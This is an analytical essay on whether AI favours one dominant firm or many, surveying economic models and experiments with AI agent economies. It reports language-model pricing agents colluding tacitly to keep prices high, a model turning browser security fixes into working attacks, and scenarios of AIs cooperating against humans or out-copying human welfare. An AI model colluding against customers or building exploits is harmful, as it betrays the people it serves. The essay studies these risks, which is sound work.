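A follower may not need the best model to remain dangerous to the leader. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. Any given level of this ability becomes available to everyone within months, and a state that has it can retaliate against a more advanced rival. The threat of retaliation might deter the leader less if it first used its better AI to repair its own software.

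### What equal scores leave out

If two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could still run more copies. With the current division of computing power, the United States could run about seven times as many as China. In Davidson's growth model, the copies are the workers, whether they conduct research or direct factories, so a country could match the leader on every benchmark and still have a much smaller AI workforce.

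More efficient models make up for some of this. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But V4-Pro got less far in the attack, and prices include profit as well as the cost of running the chips.

Revenue, which buys chips for the next model, is also very unequal. Anthropic's annual revenue rate has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, while Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

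The United States leads in AI models but has important weaknesses in the wider economy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024, though the figures leave out China's large government spending. About 37% of top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Nvidia relies on minerals that China dominates, so each country can restrict something the other needs.

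Countries that build no leading models can also adopt them quickly. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest shares of people using generative AI in late 2025, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth. This use may raise living standards without giving a country much power, because it depends on models and chips that others can withhold.

China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. Electricity and factories matter little while AI mostly writes software, but they would matter much more once AI systems could direct robots that build more robots. A country whose models were seven months behind could then have the larger industrial base for putting them to work, if it also had enough chips to run them.

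## Whether AI production favours one firm or many

No AI developer has stayed ahead of its rivals for long. That could change if one huge company can use AI more productively than many smaller ones. For almost a century, economists have asked what stops a successful firm from growing until it produces everything, and some now think AI will remove the obstacles.

### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. A firm can make what it needs or buy it. To buy, it has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce the contract. Making things in-house avoids this work but gives managers more to oversee, which they do less well as the firm grows. On Coase's account, a firm expands until one more activity would cost more to organize in-house than to contract out.

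Suppose contracting out each activity costs a firm $50,000 a year in searching, bargaining and legal fees. Organizing its first activity in-house costs $1,000 a year, the second $2,000, and so on. The firm does 50 activities itself and buys the rest. If AI halves the cost of organizing, the firm expands to 100 activities. If AI also halves the cost of contracting, the firm shrinks back to 50. So AI makes firms larger only if it cuts the cost of organizing by a larger percentage than the cost of contracting.

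Hanson applies this reasoning to AI in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks people who expect one AI system to do everything are repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms. A firm usually gains by making something itself only if the work must fit closely with its main decisions or is hard to cover with a useful contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson adds that some technology firms are large for other reasons. For example, governments tax and regulate sales between firms but not transfers within one, and the fixed costs of complying with regulation burden small firms most.

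### Two economies of many minds

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes what an advanced economy without a single dominant AI might look like. In his model, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", each service does a limited job with limited time and resources. A translation system, for instance, may need to know a great deal about the world, but it only translates. The collection as a whole is generally intelligent because some services develop new ones. When a customer needs something no existing service can do, the development services build and train a system for it.

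Improvement in this model is also spread across the many tasks of AI research, such as designing algorithms and testing systems. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of these tasks, without any single system having to rewrite itself. Drexler argues that an agent that could rewrite itself would add little, because anyone with the technology to build it could more easily build services instead. He also expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, where speed matters less than in battle or trading and people have time to evaluate an AI's advice.

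Drexler's model describes how AI systems are built and leaves open who owns them, so one company could own every service. One of his section titles describes automated research as "compatible with both strong and weak centralization", and he expects some human organizations to use AI services to pursue power. A world of narrow services might therefore be safe from a rogue AI agent but still have a single ruler.

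Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which many competing firms use emulated human minds, or "ems", although he thought ems were the one case in which a single project might leap ahead. Because owners can copy a trained worker at will, wages fall to about the cost of running an em. If an em cost $2,000 a year to run and could earn $10,000, owners would keep making copies until the difference had almost disappeared. The economy doubles roughly every month, and most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

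All the em copies of one person form a clan, whose members tend to trust one another and may share money and legal responsibility. Firms still compete and hire from different clans. Since ems think like people, they would still misunderstand each other and pursue their own interests, so Coase's limits on firm size would still apply to some extent. But members of one clan could work for many rival firms, and if they were more loyal to the clan than to their employers, the economy would have fewer independent powers than firms.

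Hanson mostly assumes competition and works out its consequences, so the book is weak evidence that competition would last. It does show that many firms could still compete even with very fast growth and unlimited copying, as long as no one firm controls the emulations.

### Whether one agent would beat a collection of services

Several of Drexler's critics, quoted in Hanson's post, doubt that a collection of narrow services could compete with one capable agent. Rohin Shah argues that in deep learning, a system trained to do a whole task usually beats one that engineers assemble from parts. He expects services to come first because they need less computing power, but he expects a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once developers can build one. Another critic points out that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that merging services may be cheaper when many of them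 need similar abilities.

Peter McCluskey uses the example of curing cancer. Under Drexler's approach, people would divide the project into narrower goals and check that each is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thinks this might take hours or months longer than giving the whole job to an agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling.

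Hanson replies that novices have often underestimated how much structure large software systems need, just as people have overestimated how easily firms can become huge. Even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and he expects systems with a much wider scope to need more.

The success of general models counted against Hanson in his debate with Yudkowsky, and it also supports Shah's view of how abilities are learned. Hanson's point about structure better fits the products built around those models, which usually add search engines, stores of documents and programs that check the results. Neither outcome settles how many firms there will be. Several companies sell models that can each do most kinds of mental work, so a general agent can beat specialized services without any one company beating the others.

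### How AI could make firms larger

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that many of the obstacles to a firm's growth come from its human workers. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather not work, so firms pay for meetings, supervision and bonuses. AI agents could exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to train them not to shirk. A firm could also copy what one agent learned on the job to all the others, which would give the firm with the most agents an advantage. If skills learned in one industry were useful in another, the firm would have a reason to expand into both.

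Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. Maintaining very different capabilities in one firm is costly. As AI lowers this cost, and as different markets begin to value the same capabilities, the economy jumps from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across industries. Because the change is sudden, years of stable competition would be poor evidence that competition will last. But Hadfield and Koh note that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, since it may face other large firms in every market.

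They also give reasons to doubt that AI will remove the costs of management. Developers cannot fully specify what they want an AI to do, just as employers cannot write a contract that covers everything, so a firm may not get the obedient workforce it paid for. If all of a firm's AI agents are copies of one model, they may also make the same mistake at the same time. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off the value of shares in 15 minutes.

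AI could also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders, by searching for suppliers, comparing prices and negotiating. Two AI agents might read each other's code before making a deal, which in theory lets them cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents still lack the legal identities and registration that help people and firms enforce contracts. Until governments provide them, firms have a reason to keep more of their agents' dealings in-house.

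In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig start from a debate about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a well-informed planning board could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that no board could be well enough informed, because much of what matters is local knowledge that people cannot easily write down or send to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning local knowledge into data and letting a central office process far more of it.

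Their model can be pictured as two café managers and a headquarters. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. The parties then divide the income according to what each adds to the various groups they could form. Suppose an extra hour of effort is worth 1 when the manager works with headquarters and a single café. If the manager owns the café, the part of the reward that depends on ownership is

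1/6 + α/2,

where α is the share of that value the manager could still earn alone. If headquarters owns and coordinates both cafés, each hour is worth λ instead of 1, but the manager can earn nothing alone. The reward is then λ/6. Central ownership therefore gives managers a stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could earn 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. Central ownership can be better even when coordination raises it by less, because headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés.

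All this assumes that headquarters knows what the managers know. If it doesn't, it cannot run a café without the manager, and owning both cafés brings no gain from coordination, so the managers should own them. This is Hayek's case. AI changes that conclusion if sales records and customer data can replace the manager's knowledge.

The amount of information headquarters can handle matters just as much. In a chain of 100 cafés, again with α at 20%, coordination must make effort six times as valuable to meet the model's condition if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination only has to raise the value of effort by just over 20%.

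The model favours the centre by assuming that managers can bargain with headquarters but not with each other. Cafés that shared an ordering system or paid for the same AI model might get many of the gains from coordination while staying independent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also give local owners the knowledge held at headquarters, but they expect centralization to win where coordination matters a lot.

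The evidence offered for concentration comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger. This is good evidence that computers helped national chains displace local shops, but much weaker evidence that one chain will displace the others, since roughly 60% of sales still go to firms outside the top four.

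Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe limits that would remain if AI made every decision. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, for example, so a rover there has to act on its own. But the rover still belongs to the space agency that sent it, which shows that an owner can delegate decisions without giving up power.

If AI made it practical to run a whole industry from one headquarters, a government might be able to run a country's economy the same way. This would weaken Davidson's argument that the United States probably couldn't coordinate a ban on selling AI services abroad.

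### Whether copies of an AI need to trade

A LessWrong essay, *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, goes further and argues that advanced AI would make markets unnecessary. People trade because they cannot merge their minds. They learn slowly, fail to pass on much of what they know when they teach, and cannot practise law and medicine at once. An AI that had mastered contract law could give the skill to another by copying the relevant parameters. Prices and contracts would then be as pointless between AIs as between the two halves of a brain. The essay's main evidence is that the leading general models are best at almost every task, which leaves little room for specialists.

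Several readers replied that each copy still needs its own context, the information relevant to its job. A model can hold only a limited amount of context at once. If AIs keep learning after release, copies with different experiences may no longer be able to exchange parameters easily. One reader suggested that the important question is whether the number of useful contexts grows faster than a single model's capacity to learn them, and guessed that it always will. The essay's author answered that most jobs need little context, since people usually become competent at a new one within about three years.

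Other replies concern trust. Companies keep secrets from one another, and an AI that accepts parameters from a stranger may be sabotaged. These objections are stronger because they would still apply if context were unlimited. The essay explains why one owner's copies might not need a market among themselves, but not why rival owners would merge their AIs. It also notes that companies quickly absorb each other's innovations, which suggests that rivals would not need to merge, since this copying would help several similar companies survive.

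### Studies of AI markets

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines what it costs companies today to make foundation models, large general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training one is expensive, adapting it costs much less, and answering each question costs very little. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year to run for each customer, a company with 100 million customers has an average cost of $15 per customer, while a rival with 10 million has an average of $105. Since the same model can write software and plan holidays, a developer can also spread its training costs over many industries.

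These economies of scale and scope favour large companies, but Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition. In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, but 16 developers had surpassed the original version by November 2024. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as economists expect when companies with nearly identical products keep undercutting one another. Such low prices may not last, because they leave nothing to pay for training. Intense competition could therefore lead to concentration by forcing companies without rich backers out of the market.

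Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *The polarity problem*, and the law professor Peter Salib think AI is unlikely to be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), they argue that high training costs are not enough to make it one, because those costs must also be large relative to the market. They compare a training cost of about $1 billion for GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models and $13 billion in revenue. The cost of training a model of a given ability also halves about every eight months. They write that railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

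They also doubt that a company's model improves as it gains users, the way a social network becomes more useful to its members as others join. Developers now improve their models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so user data matters less than it did. Hadfield and Koh, by contrast, expect agents to produce valuable training data as they work. If they are right, the company with the most working agents could still gain a lead.

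The comparison of costs is less convincing because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for research and failed experiments, which cost far more than one successful training run. The essay's best-known example, DeepSeek's V3, beat GPT-4 after a training run that cost about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the $5 million leaves out earlier research, but they reply that others can now copy the result without repeating that research.

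Spending on computing power for the leading models has also roughly tripled every year, according to Korinek and Vipra. If that continued while the cost of any given ability halved every eight months, a follower eight months behind would always pay about a quarter of what the leader was paying. But the follower's costs would triple every year too, rising from $5 million, for example, to about $1.2 billion in five years. Fewer and fewer companies could afford to follow unless their revenue grew just as fast.

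Industries that use AI may become more concentrated even if the industry that makes it doesn't. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models an economy in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms adopt first because they can spread the cost over more sales. When AI gets cheaper, these firms expand, which raises concentration. Cheaper AI also lets smaller firms adopt it and win back customers, which lowers concentration. On balance, concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI, then falls. Adoption in the United States is about 18%, so the model predicts that concentration will fall as AI spreads further.

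American data fit this pattern loosely. Firooz and colleagues measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI use grew one standard deviation faster. From 2019 to 2025 this link almost disappeared. But markups, the gap between prices and costs, still rose more where AI use grew faster, so large firms did not become less profitable.

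The forecast is fragile because the model's version of today's economy has 15.2% of firms using AI, almost exactly at the turning point. The model also assumes many AI developers and free entry into their industry, so it cannot show whether one developer will dominate. Its firms still need human workers, but firms that use much more advanced AI may not.

### From a monopoly to power over a civilization

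A company can monopolize a market and still have little power over the world. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil, but in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered its break-up, and the company obeyed. A monopolist in AI would have more power than Standard Oil only if its market became a much larger part of the economy, or if governments could no longer make it obey.

The market for generative AI was worth about $3 billion in 2023, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. Korinek and Vipra cite forecasts that the technology could underpin 7 to 10% of world output within a decade. If one company sold AI services worth 10% of today's output and kept a third of that as profit, it would earn about $3.3 trillion a year. At that rate, it would take about 120 years to buy the $400 trillion of physical capital that Davidson's company has to match.

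The result changes if AI can do nearly all work. Korinek and Vipra point out that the market for AI models would then be the entire economy. Workers now earn roughly half of the world's income, so a monopolist that captured their share would receive about $50 trillion a year and could buy the same capital in eight years. This assumes that customers have no other supplier, owners are willing to sell and no government taxes the money away. The first assumption would fail under competition, since even a rival with a slightly worse model would limit what the leader could charge.

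In the past, companies needed more than money to control territory. The East India Company held a monopoly on British trade with Asia, but it came to rule much of India because it also had the right to collect taxes and an army that at its height was about twice the size of Britain's own. The British government was still able to take over its territories in 1858. An AI company would be harder to take over if the government's own army, police and tax offices ran on its models. A government with several suppliers could switch to another company's models, but a government with only one might need that company's help to discipline it.

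A company might also gain political power gradually. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that firms with large profits can spend more on lobbying, and that AI companies increasingly influence what people read when they search for news or ask for a summary. They add that people may invest less in education if AI lowers its rewards, which could weaken democracy in the long run. None of this requires a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies compete hard and earn very thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful".

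An industry with many firms may also be less competitive than it looks. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without any instruction to cooperate, and similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. They suggest a developer could sell agents that are good at cooperating in this way to all the firms in an industry. If thousands of competing firms, or several countries in a bloc, ran on copies of one model that put its developer's interests first, the developer could have power over all of them without owning any.

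## Experiments and simulations with economies of AI agents

Researchers have begun building small artificial economies to study how AI agents compete and trade. In some, language models bid for work, set prices or haggle. Others consist only of equations, which show what follows from a set of assumptions.

### A generalist among specialists

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which AI agents compete for the right to work on a task. All the agents run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, bids and wealth. At each step, agents enter an auction if they judge themselves able to help. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If the task succeeds, the agent that acted last collects the reward.

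Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator bids 5 and a writer bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 5 from the calculator, a profit of 3. The calculator pays 5 and receives 8, also a profit of 3, and the writer pays 8 and collects 10. An agent therefore makes money only if it leaves the task in a state the next agent will pay for. All agents pay rent. Bankrupt agents disappear, and wealthy ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

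Agents limited to short answers solved 15.9% of competition mathematics problems before this process began. Afterwards they averaged 43.9% and reached 57% in their best run. A single agent that used the same model without these restrictions solved 51.9%, which is above the market's average but below its best run. On financial research the market averaged 52.5% and a single agent scored 45%, but the test had only 20 questions, so the difference is one or two questions.

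Each specialist in the financial task had one of four tools, such as a search engine for company filings. Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four tools to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth of 30 training tasks, then shrank back to a single agent. The specialists in company filings and web search kept multiplying, reaching roughly five to eight agents. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions the agents accumulated. The filings specialist gathered precise advice, such as checking that a figure belongs to the right fiscal year, while the generalist gathered broad cautions about every part of the job.

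That explanation suggests that the result reflects limited space in the prompt more than a general law. The generalist had more tools than its competitors but no more ability, because all the agents used the same fixed model. It could learn only by rewriting its instructions, where advice about one tool leaves less room for advice about another. Training the model itself might remove this limit, and Rohin Shah's argument that general systems usually beat systems assembled from parts is about that kind of training.

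The rules of the market also protected the specialists. Bids never change, and each newcomer bids slightly more than the best competitor, so it always wins its first auction. A rich agent survives and reproduces, but it cannot spend its money on better tools or on keeping newcomers out. Qi and colleagues also prove that bankruptcy eliminates a group of colluding agents only if every part of the group that might survive loses money dealing with outsiders, so a cartel that breaks even can last and may become a monopoly.

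### When the strongest agents buy only from each other

Ricardo's argument implies that a weaker party can usually find something to sell to a stronger one. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu et al., 2026) describes an economy in which this fails. The total amount of money is fixed, and each agent spends a constant share of its money on each supplier, including itself. An agent keeps the money it spends on itself, but money it spends on others comes back only if they buy from it.

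Suppose agent A spends a share p of its money on B in each round, and B spends a share q of its money on A. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of all the money. If each dollar brings A a benefit of a when A supplies itself and b when B supplies it, A's benefit per round is

q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q).

A gains by buying more from B only if q is greater than a/(b − a). Since q cannot exceed 1, b must be at least twice a for A to gain. The same applies to B, so the two trade only if each can at least double what it gets for a dollar.

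If each can get only 50% more by trading, both refuse, although trading would make both better off. The table lists A's benefit and then B's, with a equal to 1, b equal to 1.5 and each agent starting with half the money.

| | B buys from A | B buys from itself |
|---|---|---|
| A buys from B | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 |
| A buys from itself | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A does better by keeping its money, whatever B does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it leaves each agent with 0.5 instead of the 0.75 each would get if both bought. Even when trade more than doubles the benefit for both agents, not trading is still an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by being the first to buy.

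Cai and colleagues then consider two strong AI agents and two weaker humans, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs therefore never buy from the humans, so money the humans spend on the AIs never comes back to them. If both humans spent 10% of their money on the AIs in every round, they would have about 35% of it left after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. In equilibrium the humans avoid this by trading only with each other, so they get no benefit from the AIs.

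The result depends mainly on fixed prices. A dollar always buys the same benefit from a given seller, so a human can't attract AI customers by charging less. In a real economy, when money flows out of a community, its wages or currency tend to fall until outsiders find something there worth buying. The model also has only one kind of product, so there can be no comparative advantage, and the humans own no land or minerals that the AIs might need. Agents care only about the distant future, so a large benefit today can't make up for even a small permanent loss.

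Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) relax the last assumption in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*. They propose a general method based on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Their example of trade has two humans, one AI and a single unit of wealth that passes from buyer to seller. They solve it by hand, so the result doesn't show whether learning agents would behave this way.

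| Buyer | Benefit from the first human | Benefit from the second human | Benefit from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human | – | 5 | 100 |
| Second human | 100 | – | 80 |
| AI | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

The AI always buys from itself, so if the first human buys from the AI, the purchase brings a benefit of 100 but the wealth never returns. If the first human buys from the second instead, the wealth comes back every other round. The benefits are then worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total, where γ is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next round. This exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. If a round lasts a year, a person who discounts the future by more than about 2.6% a year would buy from the AI, and the other human would lose a customer for good. So one fairly impatient member can undo the community's avoidance of the AI, even if avoiding it is in the community's long-term interest.

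The AI gets 1,000 from spending on itself and 30 from spending on a human. If prices were flexible, the human could become the better buy by cutting the price to less than 3% of its original level. Trade would then resume, but on much worse terms for the human. The two models are therefore weak evidence that trade with superior AI would stop, but they support the worry that people's gains from trade may be too small to live on.

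### Sellers that keep prices high without an agreement

Many separate agents might also behave as one. Hadfield and Koh describe pricing algorithms that did this by learning to keep prices high. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and three other economists, two simple algorithms set prices against each other thousands of times with no way to communicate. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) reviews this experiment and later work, including a study of German petrol stations. The study found that in places with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

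Language models can learn this in much less time. In 2024 Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the market designed by Calvano's team and told them only to maximize long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, though small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference to their prices. Their written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues planted this concern in the agents' reasoning and found that prices rose significantly, which suggests that the concern helped cause the high prices.

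These agents were all copies of one model, so they might have coordinated only because they reasoned alike. Lee tested this with cheap models from four developers, in markets with four sellers and 200 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. Sellers had a strong incentive to undercut each other, since one that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

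When all four sellers ran on Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for sellers running on Google's Gemini and 24% for those on DeepSeek. Sellers running on OpenAI's GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models. Only the market where each seller used a different developer's model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

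The sellers treated customers almost as a single company would, but still competed with each other for profits. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept its prices high and lost customers to competitors that charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Buying pricing agents from several developers may therefore fail to protect customers, even though no seller gains control over the others.

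Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, find that the outcome also depends on how a company sets up its agent. They studied a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Agents that saw each rival's past prices and chose a new price in every round kept prices high. Agents that received a summary of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to try over the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different designs, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other undercut it, and both still charged more than the product cost to make.

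Researchers disagree about whether an instruction can stop collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), simply asking AI agents not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. The sellers in that study chose quantities instead of prices, which may explain the different result. Even if the instruction works, a company that profits from high prices has little reason to give it unless required to.

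These results give some support to Yudkowsky's view that AI systems could cooperate at the expense of humans, since the agents did so without exchanging messages. But holding a price is a simple form of cooperation, because every seller can see a deviation immediately and respond in the next round. To seize human property together, AI systems would have to divide what they took and trust one another during the attempt.

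### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had AI models haggle as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Stronger models generally got better deals. GPT-3.5 was the weakest in both roles, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were near the top. Among the Qwen models, larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's choice of model affected the outcome more than the buyer's did.

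*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measures how well 18 models bargain with simulated suppliers. On its scale, a buyer that accepts the first offer keeps 50% of the range over which the two could bargain. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Results varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier.

But a more capable model does not always bargain harder. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers using GPT-4o-mini made $3,349 per deal, while buyers using the newer GPT-5.2 made $2,059, because GPT-5.2 left more of the gain to the seller. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that a model's size had no consistent link to its success, and that every model did worse as a buyer when it faced a monopoly. A buyer with no alternative supplier may therefore get a poor deal however well its agent negotiates.

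GPT-5.2's generosity may be a habit from its training that an owner could change. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are, and that an AI's eagerness should be easier to adjust than a person's. If everyone made their AI less eager, many worthwhile deals would fail. The buyers in *E-Commerce Bench* show no sign of such reluctance yet, since only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

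Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that differences between people's AI agents could continually widen inequality across a society. They expect personal AI assistants to negotiate constantly for their users, much as trading algorithms buy and sell shares. People with the best models, the most computing power and the best information would win more often, and AI agents can make far more deals than people can.

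Frequent bargaining alone does not concentrate wealth without limit. Suppose two people start with $100 each and make repeated deals that each create $1, of which the person with the better agent gets 60 cents. After 100 deals they have $160 and $140. However many deals they make, the richer one will never have more than one and a half times as much as the other. That ratio can grow without limit if each deal instead earns a return on existing wealth. If one person earns 6% per round and the other 4%, the richer one has almost seven times as much after 100 rounds. Reinvesting the profits in better agents would widen the gap further.

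As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user an equal amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. They acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly and make better use of what they win. They also propose keeping the agents' economy partly separate from the human one so that a crash in one would not spread to the other. Many companies and governments would have to cooperate to maintain that separation, because no single one controls it.

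### Many machines and no human consumption

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy that stays divided among a huge number of machines while people end up with nothing. Each machine's software determines how many copies the machine makes of itself before it produces anything for people. Electricity is limited, so people do best if each machine makes exactly one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods.

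Now suppose a software error creates a few machines that make 1.1 copies each on average. If they start as one machine in every thousand and nothing limits their growth, they will outnumber the ordinary machines by about 14 to 1 after 100 generations. Each generation of these machines produces slightly less for people.

The market can prevent this if buyers know exactly what each machine's software does. A machine that makes too many copies of itself then sells at a low price, so firms have little reason to buy electricity for it and it dies out. But when buyers have even slightly imperfect information, small deviations are hard to detect. Ely and Szentes show that as a deviation gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in copying itself. For example, if the penalty were the square of the advantage, a machine that copied itself 10% faster would face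 a penalty of 1%, and one that copied itself 1% faster would face only 0.01%. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only more machines and humans consume nothing.

People in this model own the firms and can still cut off a machine's electricity. They fail to save themselves because each firm responds only to prices, and there is no government to inspect machines or ban the ones that copy too much. The model also assumes that copying errors go undetected, although an owner can catch an accidental change by comparing copied software with the original, bit by bit. The danger is more plausible when AI systems design or train their successors, because the owner then has no original to compare against. The model makes precise the worry that competition favours AI systems that devote nothing to human welfare, and it shows that preventing a single winner would not remove that danger.

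### Short runs and fixed rules

Each of Lee's experiments ran for 200 rounds, which is less than seven months if sellers set prices once a day. In Bichler and colleagues' tests of older pricing algorithms, some markets needed up to ten million rounds to reach the competitive price. A researcher who stopped those tests after 200 rounds would have recorded high prices. Markets with two or more GPT sellers never settled in Lee's experiment, so their long-run behaviour is unknown.

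The rules of an experiment can also decide its outcome in advance. Lee's markets always have four sellers because none of them can go bankrupt, merge with a rival or buy one, so the experiment cannot show whether all four would last. The number of agents can change in *Economy of Minds*, but the agents can't rewrite the auction's rules. In all of these economies, wealth changes hands only through trade or rules set by the researchers. The agents can't steal, conquer or capture a government, though these are among the main ways a division of power could end.

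Experiments with small economies are better for disproving sweeping claims than for making forecasts. One experiment is enough to show that buying from different developers does not guarantee competition, or that an agent with every tool does not always win. But these experiments can't be used to estimate how likely a civilization is to stay multipolar, because that depends on choices their agents don't have. A more relevant experiment would let agents spend their winnings on computing power, buy out their rivals and vote on the rules, and would run long enough for one of them to try to take control.
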